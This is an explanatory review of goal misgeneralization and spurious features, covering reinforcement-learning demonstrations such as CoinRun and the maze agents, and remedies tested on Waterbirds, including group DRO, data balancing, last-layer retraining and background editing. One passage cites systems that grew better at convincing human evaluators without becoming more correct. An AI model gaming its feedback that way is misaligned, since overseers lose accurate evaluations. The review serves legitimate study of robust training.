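# Known and unknown spurious features in preventing goal misgeneralization

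## How does a spurious feature become a wrong goal?

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded. Most research on it concerns reinforcement learning, where an agent acts in a game or simulation, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. The failure starts when the agent learns to follow a spurious feature, which is one that happens to accompany the reward in training but need not do so later. The intended goal is the one the reward correctly expresses. A proxy goal is a different goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere.

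The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts at the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward was correct, but getting the coin and going right had required the same moves in every training level.

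An agent running right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its raw score can overstate its success. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Langosco and colleagues set their own baseline by counting how often an agent would touch an invisible coin, and their agents did slightly better than that.

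### What counts as a wrong goal

A system can fail in a new situation because it stops doing anything sensible or because it competently pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in one simulated 3D world, where an agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. In training, a partner bot often visits them in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it lost its capability and got stuck near the top of the map. When they swapped the partner for an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully through the obstacles and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe its past reward. Standing still or moving at random would have earned roughly zero, so the competent agent scored worse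 here than a broken one would have. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which proposes a training method for this problem, traces the distinction to Paul Christiano, who in 2018 separated benign from malign failures of generalization.

A wrongly written reward is a different fault. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls it goal misspecification and cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but not more correct. Such a system scores well on the reward it was given, and the reward needs fixing. An agent that misgeneralizes scores badly on its training reward once the situation changes. Rewriting the reward function would not have helped in CoinRun, because it already rewarded the agent only for getting the coin.

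What entitles anyone to speak of a "goal" here? Langosco and colleagues offer a formal answer. They take the path an agent follows and compare two explanations of it. One treats the path as the work of an agent pursuing some reward function, the other as the output of a "device", a fixed rule that maps observations to actions. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and yet the agent explanation gives its paths the higher probability on average:

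$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau)$$

where $\tau$ is the path. In a small grid world where both quantities can be computed, the method assigned a probability of 0.9999 to "agent" for a policy that walked reliably to the goal's old position. For a policy that wandered at random until it stumbled on a memorized route, the figure was 0.0674. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger worlds, and in the video games the researchers judged by watching what the agents did.

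Shah and colleagues use a looser test that applies to any learning system. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view the model as performing that task well. Goal misgeneralization also requires the model to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would bring the capability out. Both definitions are about behaviour, so several goals can fit the same system equally well, and the system need not represent a goal internally or have anything like a desire.

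### More coincidences, more wrong goals

Langosco and colleagues repeated the experiment in mazes. In the first version, here called Maze I, the agent was a mouse and the reward was a piece of cheese, which was always in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was then placed at random, the agent still went to the corner. The researchers also trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere within a region around the corner. These agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large, so the cheese did not have to be in exactly the same place every time for an agent to learn the wrong goal.

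In Maze II, the training target was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the agent could recognize it by colour or shape but not by position. At test time the maze held a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem). Whether this is an error depends on what the designer intended. If the task was to collect lines, the agent had the wrong goal, but nothing in its training distinguished that goal from the intended one.

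Keys and Chests is a subtler case, because the proxy is a useful step towards the real goal. The agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening a chest earns reward. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and worth collecting. The test mazes held twice as many keys as chests. There, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, even though half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

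This can also happen outside reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten example dialogues about evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the computer asked for their values before giving the answer. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. The prompt's instruction was to give the value once all variables were known, but every example also fitted the rule "ask the user something first".

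Another of their examples is small enough to check by hand. An assistant learns to book flights from two past choices by a user called Alice. It scores each flight by adding up its price, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, each multiplied by a weight, and it looks for weights under which Alice's choices come out best. Both times Alice took a non-stop night flight over two alternatives with one stop. The choices therefore impose only these conditions on the weights:

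$$3\theta_{\text{cost}} \ge \theta_{\text{stops}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{night}} \ge \theta_{\text{cost}} + \theta_{\text{stops}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{cost}} + \theta_{\text{night}} \ge \theta_{\text{stops}}$$

Alice's true weights are −1 for cost, −5 for stops and −3 for night flights, and they satisfy all three conditions. The weights 1, −5 and 2 also satisfy them, but describe someone who prefers expensive flights and night flights. Alice's dislike of stops was strong enough to explain both bookings, so the bookings barely constrained the other two weights. An assistant that learns the second set will book the worst flight on offer.

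The labels in this example are all correct, and more labels of the same kind would not determine which goal the model learns. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the same point about a model that learns to judge whether code is correct. Even if every training label is right, the model may learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the human engineer would say about it. Both are optimal in training, but they give different answers on code written to fool the engineer.

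### Why the proxy goal is often easier to learn

Langosco and colleagues state two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. First, the training situations must be varied enough for the agent to acquire robust capabilities. Otherwise it memorizes sequences of moves and fails when anything changes. Second, there must be a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but not at test time. They call these assumptions weak, because nearly every real task needs varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. CoinRun met both conditions. Its 100,000 training levels differed in layout, enemies and obstacles, so the agent learned to run and jump anywhere, but the coin was always at the end of the level, which made reaching the end a proxy for getting the coin.

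These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Which of the goals that fit the training an agent learns depends on the inductive bias of the model and the training algorithm, meaning the kinds of solution they tend to find first. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to have an advantage for two reasons. First, a proxy may rest on simpler features than the intended goal. "Right" is the same direction in every level, whereas a coin is a small pattern of pixels against a busy background. Second, a proxy may be denser, meaning that the agent can act on it more often. For instance, the agent comes across keys on the way to chests. They compare this with human evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced creatures who care about food and love.

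*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on image classifiers, describes a simplicity bias in deep networks, a tendency to use a simple pattern such as the background over an intricate one such as the object's shape, even when both predict the label equally well. Shah and colleagues treat some classifiers that rely on such simple patterns as cases of goal misgeneralization. One system meant to recognize malignant skin lesions responded to the rulers in the photographs. Another, trained on pictures in which every wolf stood on snow, called any animal on snow a wolf.

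An agent can learn a proxy goal even when the training data contain evidence against that goal. In one of Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, an agent earns reward for apples, loses reward when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters. The researchers trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present and shields are useful. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. During training, it had received reward for apples and never for shields. But training corrects only behavior that reduces reward, and a preference for shields had reduced reward very little in the 25-step episodes.

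How strong a correlation must be before an agent learns to rely on it seems to vary with the task. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports that language model agents trained by reinforcement learning can learn to choose tools based on superficial cues in the prompt, but that this largely stops when the cue matches the task less than about 80% of the time. The maze agents still relied on location when the correlation was well short of perfect. A developer therefore cannot assume that an agent will ignore a correlation just because it is imperfect in the training data.

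### Naming the feature afterwards

Langosco and colleagues still needed further experiments to find out which feature the agent had picked up, even though they had designed their CoinRun and maze tests around coincidences they already knew about.

In CoinRun, the coin lay at the right end of the level beside a tall wall, so the agent could have learned either "move right" or "move to the wall". Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. When the agent reached the wall, it carried on through 100% of the time (n = 114), which favours "move right". But the agent has two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward, and the critic's estimates were highest when the agent stood just in front of the wall. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to those estimates. A single training run had produced two proxy goals, and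 an observer who looked only at the critic would have misidentified the one behind the agent's behaviour.

"Go to the upper right corner" does not fully describe the maze agent either. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of the networks from that project, trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five block of squares in the corner. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the agent must at some point choose between the path to the cheese and the path to the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of the cases they tested. They could predict its choice with 82.4% accuracy from three distances, including the distance from the decision point to the cheese. The cheese had more influence on the choice when it was closer. They also found eleven channels in the network that track the cheese's position, and they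 could often send the agent somewhere else by editing a single number in one of them. The network had therefore learned the intended goal as well as the proxy, and the agent's surroundings influenced which one it pursued.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023), which studies the gem and the line of Maze II, is the most thorough attempt to trace a wrong goal back to its feature. Ramanauskas and Şimşek first checked what the original agent could see. The game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which erased the line completely in about half of the levels but the gem in only about a fifth. The agent's apparent preference for yellow gems may therefore have been partly a failure to see red lines. So they built a simpler maze with clearly visible objects in pure colours and trained over 1,000 agents in it. Most of these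 agents differed only in the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its levels.

Most agents trained on a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line, but many chose the line when the researchers made it green. Changing only the line's colour had made a preference for colour look like a preference for shape. The explanation is that an agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is high in both red and green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line through either the red grid or the green grid, and training does not favour either. An agent that relies on the green grid will find a green line as good as a yellow one. On plain black backgrounds, the agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green line, and this split explained a good part of their choices between gem and line (R² = 0.56).

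That leaves much unexplained, as the authors acknowledge. They expected no misgeneralization when they trained 100 agents on a red line against black, where only one grid carries any information. But given a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, the agents again split about evenly, and the authors do not know why. Among 512 agents that learned to reach a white line and differed only in their seeds, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining fully competent.

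The agent in Maze II was therefore following brightness in the green channel rather than "colour" or "shape" in the human sense, and a developer listing suspicious features beforehand would have been unlikely to include it. No general rule about colour and shape holds up either. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of various colours and shapes in mazes and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but this depended on the target. An agent trained on a red cross went for crosses, while one trained on a red diamond went for red things. Features that an agent had learned to pursue in a first stage of training also kept some influence after a second stage with a different target. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed. They argue that the many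 combinations of targets make up for this, but given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found about seeds, the preferences of any one agent should be treated with some caution.

In the video game Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, and *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports that agents can learn to position their own paddle by watching the opponent's instead of the ball. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) shows such an agent making the correct moves and reaching the maximum score, so its training performance does not reveal the shortcut.

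### Three states of knowledge

Remedies for goal misgeneralization differ mainly in how much someone has to know before training starts. Most of them began in supervised learning, where a model predicts labels for given examples, so comparing them requires a few terms from that field.

Ordinary training is called empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It pools all the training data and looks for the model $f$ with the lowest average error,

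$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big]$$

where $x$ is an input, $y$ its label and $\ell$ a measure of how wrong the prediction is. Nothing in this formula refers to the reason why a feature predicts the label. As Ye and colleagues explain, if a spurious feature correlates strongly with the label and is easier to learn, ERM will favour it. The cost appears after a distribution shift, a change between the data used for training and the data met later. Moving the coin is a distribution shift.

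A group consists of the examples that share both a label and a value of the spurious feature. Wolves and huskies, on snow and on grass, make four groups. Suppose that 95 of every 100 wolves in a data set stand on snow and 95 of every 100 huskies stand on grass. A model that classifies by the ground alone is right 95% of the time but wrong about every wolf on grass. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any group, which is zero here.

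An environment is a batch of data gathered under one set of conditions and marked as such. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) gives formal book reviews and informal tweets as examples for a model that classifies texts. The task is the same in both, while the vocabulary, the style and the accidental correlations differ. The aim is then a model whose error stays low in the worst environment it could meet, including ones absent from training:

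$$\min_f \max_{e} R^e(f)$$

Here $R^e(f)$ is the model's expected error in environment $e$. Group labels give the training algorithm the value of the spurious feature in each example, while environment labels give it only the example's source.

A developer can be in one of three situations. In the easiest, the developer knows which feature is spurious. The CoinRun developer would know that the problem is where the coin is, and could label levels by its location or place some coins at random during training. Much of the literature assumes the developer has this knowledge. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares correction methods, all but one of which need group labels.

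A developer may instead know only that the data come from different environments. For example, two designers might have made the CoinRun levels, and one might have put the coin at the right end more often than the other. Nobody has noticed this difference, but each level is labeled with its designer's name. An algorithm could then look for features that predict reward equally well in both sets of levels. The coin's usual position would fail this test, so the algorithm could identify it as spurious even though nobody had suspected it. If both designers had always put the coin at the right end, the names would not help, because position would predict reward equally well in both sets.

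In the remaining case, the developer has not identified the spurious feature and has no labels dividing the examples into groups. The agents in Pong and in the original CoinRun training were in effect trained under these conditions. *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2024) studies this setting for image classifiers and notes that earlier work assumed group labels at least in the validation data, the examples set aside for choosing among trained models.

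These positions are harder to separate in practice than in theory. *Change is Hard* (2023), a comparison of many training methods, also separates cases by whether the spurious feature is known in training, only in validation, or in neither. It classifies invariant risk minimization, the best-known method based on environments, as one that needs the feature's labels in training. If an experimenter uses the spurious feature to divide the data into environments, the feature is already known, so a good result is little evidence that the method works on features nobody has thought of.

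## What can be done when the spurious feature is named in advance?

A developer who knows which feature is spurious can respond by changing the training loss, the mix of training examples, the examples themselves, or the network's internal representation of them. Most of the evidence on how well these methods work comes from image classifiers, and much of it from a single dataset of bird images.

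### The Waterbirds data

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds data set by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The classifier has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. The background is the spurious feature. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds are in a forest. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, list the sizes of the four groups:

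| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would be right about 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%, and wrong about all 56 waterbirds on land. Those 56 images are 1.2% of the data, so getting them right improves the ordinary training objective very little.

### Minimizing the largest group loss

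Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $P_g$ for the examples in group $g$. The developer must supply the group of every training example, so for Waterbirds someone must label each picture's background as well as its bird. After training, the network takes only the picture as input.

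The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight for each group. Whenever it draws an example, it multiplies the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows with the loss, then rescales all the weights to sum to one. It then adjusts the network by a step proportional to the group's weight. If the network keeps misclassifying waterbirds on land, those 56 images come to dominate training until the network improves on them and another group has a higher loss.

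Minimizing the largest group loss instead of the average loss, as group DRO does, can make surprisingly little difference with a large network. Such a network can memorize its training set, and once its loss is near zero on every example, neither quantity can fall much further. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs in which the label is hair colour and the spurious feature is gender. With standard settings, ordinary training and group DRO both reached 41.1% worst-group test accuracy on it, despite near-perfect training accuracy on every group.

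The researchers therefore made memorization harder, either by penalizing large weights heavily or by stopping after one pass through the data. A network that cannot fit every example must do worse on some of them, and the training objective affects which ones. With the heavy penalty on Waterbirds, ordinary training fell to 21.3% worst-group accuracy, while group DRO reached 84.6%. Because small groups tend to do worse on new data than in training, the researchers then added a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the size of the group and $C$ is a constant. This raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 90.5%. In their final comparison, which searched over more settings, group DRO reached 91.4% and ordinary training 63.7%, but group DRO's average accuracy was lower, at 93.5% compared with 97.0%.

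Group DRO gives more weight to groups with high loss, so it can end up concentrating on mislabelled examples, which also have high loss. Jo and colleagues flipped some of the Waterbirds training labels at random. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% with no added errors to 72.9% with 10% of labels flipped, and to 52.2% with 30%. Their own method, which sets weights by how closely each training image resembles a small reference set of validation images with known groups, still reached 85.3% with 30% of labels flipped. Someone still has to name the spurious feature, but only the validation data needs group labels.

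### Balancing the groups or the last layer

A simpler remedy is to balance the groups. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) tests two ways of doing this. Subsampling discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest one. On Waterbirds that leaves 56 images per group, or 224 out of 4,795. Reweighting keeps all the images but draws from each group equally often. With either method, the background no longer predicts the type of bird.

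In the same study, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 89.1% with subsampling, 87.6% with reweighting and 87.1% with group DRO. Group DRO did much better than the other two methods on only one of four data sets, MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another and the spurious feature is a word like "never". Subsampling also made training much faster because it discarded 95% of the data.

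Ordinary training scored 85.5% in this study, over 20 points more than Sagawa and colleagues had found. Model selection, which means choosing the settings and when to stop training, may partly explain the difference. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and chose the one with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. That requires group labels, so even their "ordinary" training used the named feature. When they selected by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by between 10 and 24 points depending on the method, averaged over the four data sets. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

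Reducing a spurious correlation in the training data does not always produce a robust model. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied methods that shrink a training set by, for instance, keeping only the most difficult examples. Some of these methods weakened the spurious correlation without using group labels, but models trained on the smaller sets were not reliably better on the worst-performing group.

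Last-layer retraining is based on the observation that a network may learn useful features without making full use of them. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested networks trained on Waterbirds in the ordinary way on images of the same birds against plain grey backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. It rose from 38.4% to 94% for a network whose training set contained no exceptions to the usual pairing of bird and background. These networks had learned to recognize the birds, but their final layer, which combines the learned features into a decision, gave too much weight to the background.

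Their method, deep feature reweighting or DFR, has three steps:

1. Train a network on all the data in the ordinary way.
2. Discard its last layer and keep everything before it fixed.
3. Train a new last layer on a small set in which all the groups are equally large.

"Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations" retrains only a network's last layer, using data in which every combination of class and spurious feature is equally common. For Waterbirds, this balanced set came from the validation data. The smallest of the four groups there contain 133 images each, so 532 images with known backgrounds were enough to raise worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. The new layer is a linear classifier that takes minutes to train, even on far larger data sets.

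Retraining the last layer can only work if the earlier layers represent the intended feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this limit on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and the object to be classified in the bottom half. When the objects were cars and trucks and the digit matched the label in every training image, a new last layer could not identify the object well. It could when the objects were easier to classify, or when the digit did not match the label in 1% of the images.

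The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied had channels that tracked the cheese, and a new last layer could use them. In CoinRun, a visible coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates, so retraining the critic's last layer might achieve much less.

### Changing the feature and keeping the label

Counterfactual augmentation creates the missing examples by changing the spurious feature in a training example and keeping the label. For Waterbirds, that means giving each bird a new background.

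Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, automated this. They marked by hand which patches of 287 images belonged to the bird, then trained a small network on these to find the bird in all the other images. An image-generating model filled the hole each bird left behind to make a complete background. During training, the program kept pasting slightly shifted, resized and rotated birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds. The developer has to know that the background is the problem, but does not have to label each picture's background as water or land.

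The advantage of this approach appears when the training data contain no exceptions. Roder and Schweighofer removed all 240 images in the two small groups, so that every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 82.2% to 27.6% and DFR's from 90.7% to 15.1%, both below the 33.4% that ordinary training reached. Neither method can give more weight to a group that has no members. Background swapping reached about 92%, 13 points more than the next best method, which needs an exact outline of the object in every training image. The original CoinRun levels also contained no exceptions.

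An edit can also go wrong by changing what the label refers to. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) tested this on a version of Waterbirds with a second spurious feature, a watermark that agrees with the label 90% of the time. Alavi randomized the backgrounds but not the watermarks, and in some images replaced the bird with one of the other type while keeping the old label. With 5% bad edits, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. The bad edits make the bird less predictive of the label but leave the watermark as predictive as before, so the network relies more on the watermark. When Alavi randomized both features, the network tolerated more bad edits.

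Edits can also fail to change the feature. Alavi's program reached 94.0% worst-group accuracy on the original Waterbirds with exact background swaps, and 80.0% when an image-editing model made the changes. That model rarely damaged the bird or other object, but only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed an automatic check changed the background from one type to the other.

### Removing the feature from the representation

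Concept erasure leaves the data alone and changes what the network computes from them. Inside a network, each input becomes a long list of numbers, a vector $h$. If a feature such as the background corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors, one can subtract that direction from every vector:

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

where $v$ is a vector of length one pointing along the feature's direction. To find $v$, the developer needs examples with labels for the feature and can train a linear classifier to predict the feature from $h$. A feature may lie along several directions, so the usual procedure is to erase one, train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until linear classifiers do no better than chance. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey about language models, suggests this technique, under the name of nullspace projection, as a guide for dealing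 with several shortcuts at once.

Correlated features make it difficult to choose which direction to erase, as the Waterbirds counts show. Suppose that a network represents each picture by two numbers, one for the bird (+1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird) and one for the background (+1 for water, −1 for land). A simple way to find the background's direction is to subtract the average vector of the land pictures from that of the water pictures. But 85% of the pictures with water backgrounds show waterbirds, compared with 1.6% of those with land backgrounds, so the two averages differ by 2 in the background number and by 1.67 in the bird number. Erasing that direction therefore also removes much of the information about the bird. The distance between a waterbird on water and a landbird on land shrinks from 2.83 to 0.25, and those two groups make up 95% of the data. If the developer computes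 the averages from groups of equal size, the difference in the bird number is zero and the erasure removes only the background information.

Erasing linear directions also leaves behind anything the network encodes nonlinearly, and later layers may still use it. Roder and Schweighofer describe an alternative that adds a second output during training to predict the spurious feature, and trains the rest of the network to make that prediction fail. They did not include this method in their comparison, but they did test a related one, CORAL, which makes the internal representations of different groups statistically similar. CORAL reached 78.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, only slightly above the 74.9% of ordinary training. This result is weak evidence about erasure itself, but it gives no reason to prefer working on the representation over balancing the data.

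### Seven years of results

The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, in percent. "Balanced groups" means reweighting for Sagawa and colleagues and subsampling for Idrissi and colleagues.

| Study | Year | Ordinary training | Balanced groups | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining | Background edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | 2019 | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 | – | – |
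| Idrissi and colleagues | 2021 | 85.5 | 89.1 | 87.1 | – | – |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | 2022 | 74.9 | – | – | 92.9 | – |
| Roder and Schweighofer | 2026 | 74.9 | – | 82.2 | 90.7 | over 92 |
| Jo and colleagues | 2026 | 62.6 | – | 90.6 | 90.2 | – |
| Alavi | 2026 | 74.1 | – | 86.3 | 92.2 | 94.0 |

Results for ordinary training vary by 23 points between studies, more than the remedies differ from one another, so only figures within the same row are safely comparable. Part of the variation comes from model selection. For instance, Roder and Schweighofer stopped training based on average validation accuracy, which may explain their low figure for group DRO.

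In every row, the methods that use the named feature beat ordinary training, usually by a wide margin. But the best figure has risen by less than three points since 2019. The problem was close to solved from the start for a single named feature with at least a few exceptions in the data. The more recent gains are in harder conditions, such as wrong labels or data with no exceptions.

### Moving the coin and the cheese

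Langosco and colleagues tested the obvious fix for CoinRun, randomizing the coin's position, by training a series of agents with different percentages of randomized levels. When the coin was randomly placed in just 2% of the levels, the agents ran past it far less often, and higher percentages helped further. The variety already present in the levels had not helped because the coin was always at the end.

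Moving the coin is a form of counterfactual augmentation, which is easier in a game than with photographs. The reward rule is part of the program, so a level with a moved coin still gives the correct reward, and nobody has to check whether the edit changed the label.

Memorization plausibly explains why 2% was enough here when 5% of exceptions leaves an ordinary Waterbirds classifier relying on the background. The Waterbirds exceptions are 240 images, and a large network can learn these one by one without changing how it treats the rest. Idrissi and colleagues show this in a simulation, where an ordinary classifier uses the spurious feature for most examples and random noise to recognize the exceptions. In CoinRun, 2% of 100,000 levels is 2,000 levels, and in each of them the agent has to make a series of correct moves to reach the coin. Learning to go to the coin may be easier than memorizing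 2,000 routes.

Moving the coin in CoinRun can also guard against a proxy that the developer has not thought of. It separates the coin from the wall, which is the critic's proxy, as well as from the right-hand end, which is the actor's proxy. Removing the wall would be much less useful, because the coin would still be on the right. So where possible, it seems better to vary the thing that the agent is supposed to pursue than to vary one suspected proxy. But moving the coin does not help with features of the coin itself. If every coin is yellow, an agent may learn to pursue yellow things wherever the coins are, much as the agent in Maze II went for a yellow gem.

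The Maze I agents that kept relying on location show that such a fix can be too narrow. They did better as the region where the cheese could appear grew from size 1 to size 16, but a small region breaks only the link between the cheese and one square. The cheese is still always up and to the right, so an agent that heads that way covers most of the distance to it. A developer who describes the spurious feature as "the cheese is always in the same square" would therefore choose a fix that leaves most of the problem in place.

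The two games differ in other ways, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a few examples that fully contradict the proxy can help more than many that contradict it slightly.

Group DRO can still help when the developer names a feature that is only related to the spurious one. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their CelebA experiment, replacing gender with a related feature, whether the person was wearing lipstick, and four irrelevant ones such as glasses and smiling. Worst-group accuracy for the original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when group DRO used gender itself and 37.8% for ordinary training. Lipstick closely tracks gender in celebrity photographs, so the groups it defines still separate most of the examples that matter.

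### Features left off the list

Waterbirds has one spurious feature by design, but real data usually have several. In photographs of volleyballs, for example, both the background and the other objects in the picture can predict the label. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) describe how reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another. To study this problem, they built UrbanCars, a data set of car pictures in which the background and a second object are both correlated with the label.

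In Alavi's later tests on UrbanCars, ordinary training reached 20.0% worst-group accuracy. Just Train Twice, a method that uses a first model's mistakes to guess which examples are exceptions, raised this to 71.2%. It closed the accuracy gap for pictures with an unusual background, but widened the gap for pictures with an unusual second object to 16.4 points. Group DRO reached 80.5% and DFR 86.9%. Exact edits of both features reached 94.1% and closed all the gaps.

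Li and colleagues propose a method called Last Layer Ensemble. It alters the training images in several ways, each aimed at one kind of shortcut, and trains a separate last layer for each kind of alteration. Another part of the network estimates which kind of shift a new image shows, and the method uses that estimate to combine the separate predictions into a final answer. This addresses several shortcuts at once, but someone still has to decide which alterations to make.

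The same study shows how easily a feature can escape notice. Li and colleagues found that watermarks act as a shortcut for nearly every modern image classifier they examined, including large models with very different designs and training data. Many researchers had studied backgrounds and textures in those classifiers before anyone identified the watermark shortcut.

Alavi offers an explanation of the Whac-A-Mole effect that is simple enough to work through. In a linear model, each feature casts a vote for a label, and the strength of its vote depends on how reliable the feature was in training. If a feature agrees with the label with probability $\rho$, its strength is

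$$s = \log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

The model gets an example right if the intended feature's strength $s_c$, plus the strengths of the spurious features that happen to agree with the label, exceeds the strengths of those that disagree:

$$s_c + \sum_{\text{agree}} s_j - \sum_{\text{disagree}} s_j > 0$$

Randomizing a feature in training reduces its strength to zero.

Suppose an intended feature is right 85% of the time, a background agrees with the label 95% of the time, and a watermark agrees 90% of the time. Their strengths are 1.73, 2.94 and 2.20. In pictures where the watermark is misleading but the background is not, the background happens to offset the watermark. Before any fix, the total for these pictures is 1.73 + 2.94 − 2.20, or about 2.5, and the model classifies them correctly. After the developer randomizes the background, the total is 1.73 − 2.20, or about −0.5, and the model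 gets them wrong.

Fixing the background did help with pictures where both features are misleading, raising the total from about −3.4 to about −0.5. The model still classifies these pictures wrongly, but they are much closer to the boundary, and randomizing the watermark as well would bring them over it. Alavi proves that, in the linear model, covering more features never lowers the worst-group accuracy if every combination of misleading features counts as a group. It can, however, lower accuracy on particular groups.

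Real networks behave in roughly this way. On the version of Waterbirds with watermarks, Alavi found that randomizing the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Randomizing the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. But worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background randomized, to 85.8% with the watermark randomized, and to 98.2% with both randomized.

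A test with more features is less encouraging. Alavi added eight artificial features that correlated with the label to photographs of cats and dogs, including a coloured tint, a border and a patch in one corner. Randomizing four of these during training did not protect the network against the other four. On pictures where only features from the second set were misleading, accuracy fell by 42.4 points. Of the 15 groups of such pictures, 11 got significantly worse and none improved. This is evidence against the hope that a model trained to ignore several known shortcuts will learn to ignore shortcuts in general, although the features were artificial and the network was small.

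In the linear model, the list of spurious features need not be complete. A developer can stop adding to it once the intended feature is stronger than all the remaining spurious features combined. But the developer cannot calculate that combined strength, because it includes features that nobody has identified. Where edits are easy, adding to the list is a precaution that takes little effort. In one of Alavi's experiments with text, training on all 12 available kinds of rewriting worked at least as well as any attempt to select the relevant ones, although the gain over ordinary training was under six points.

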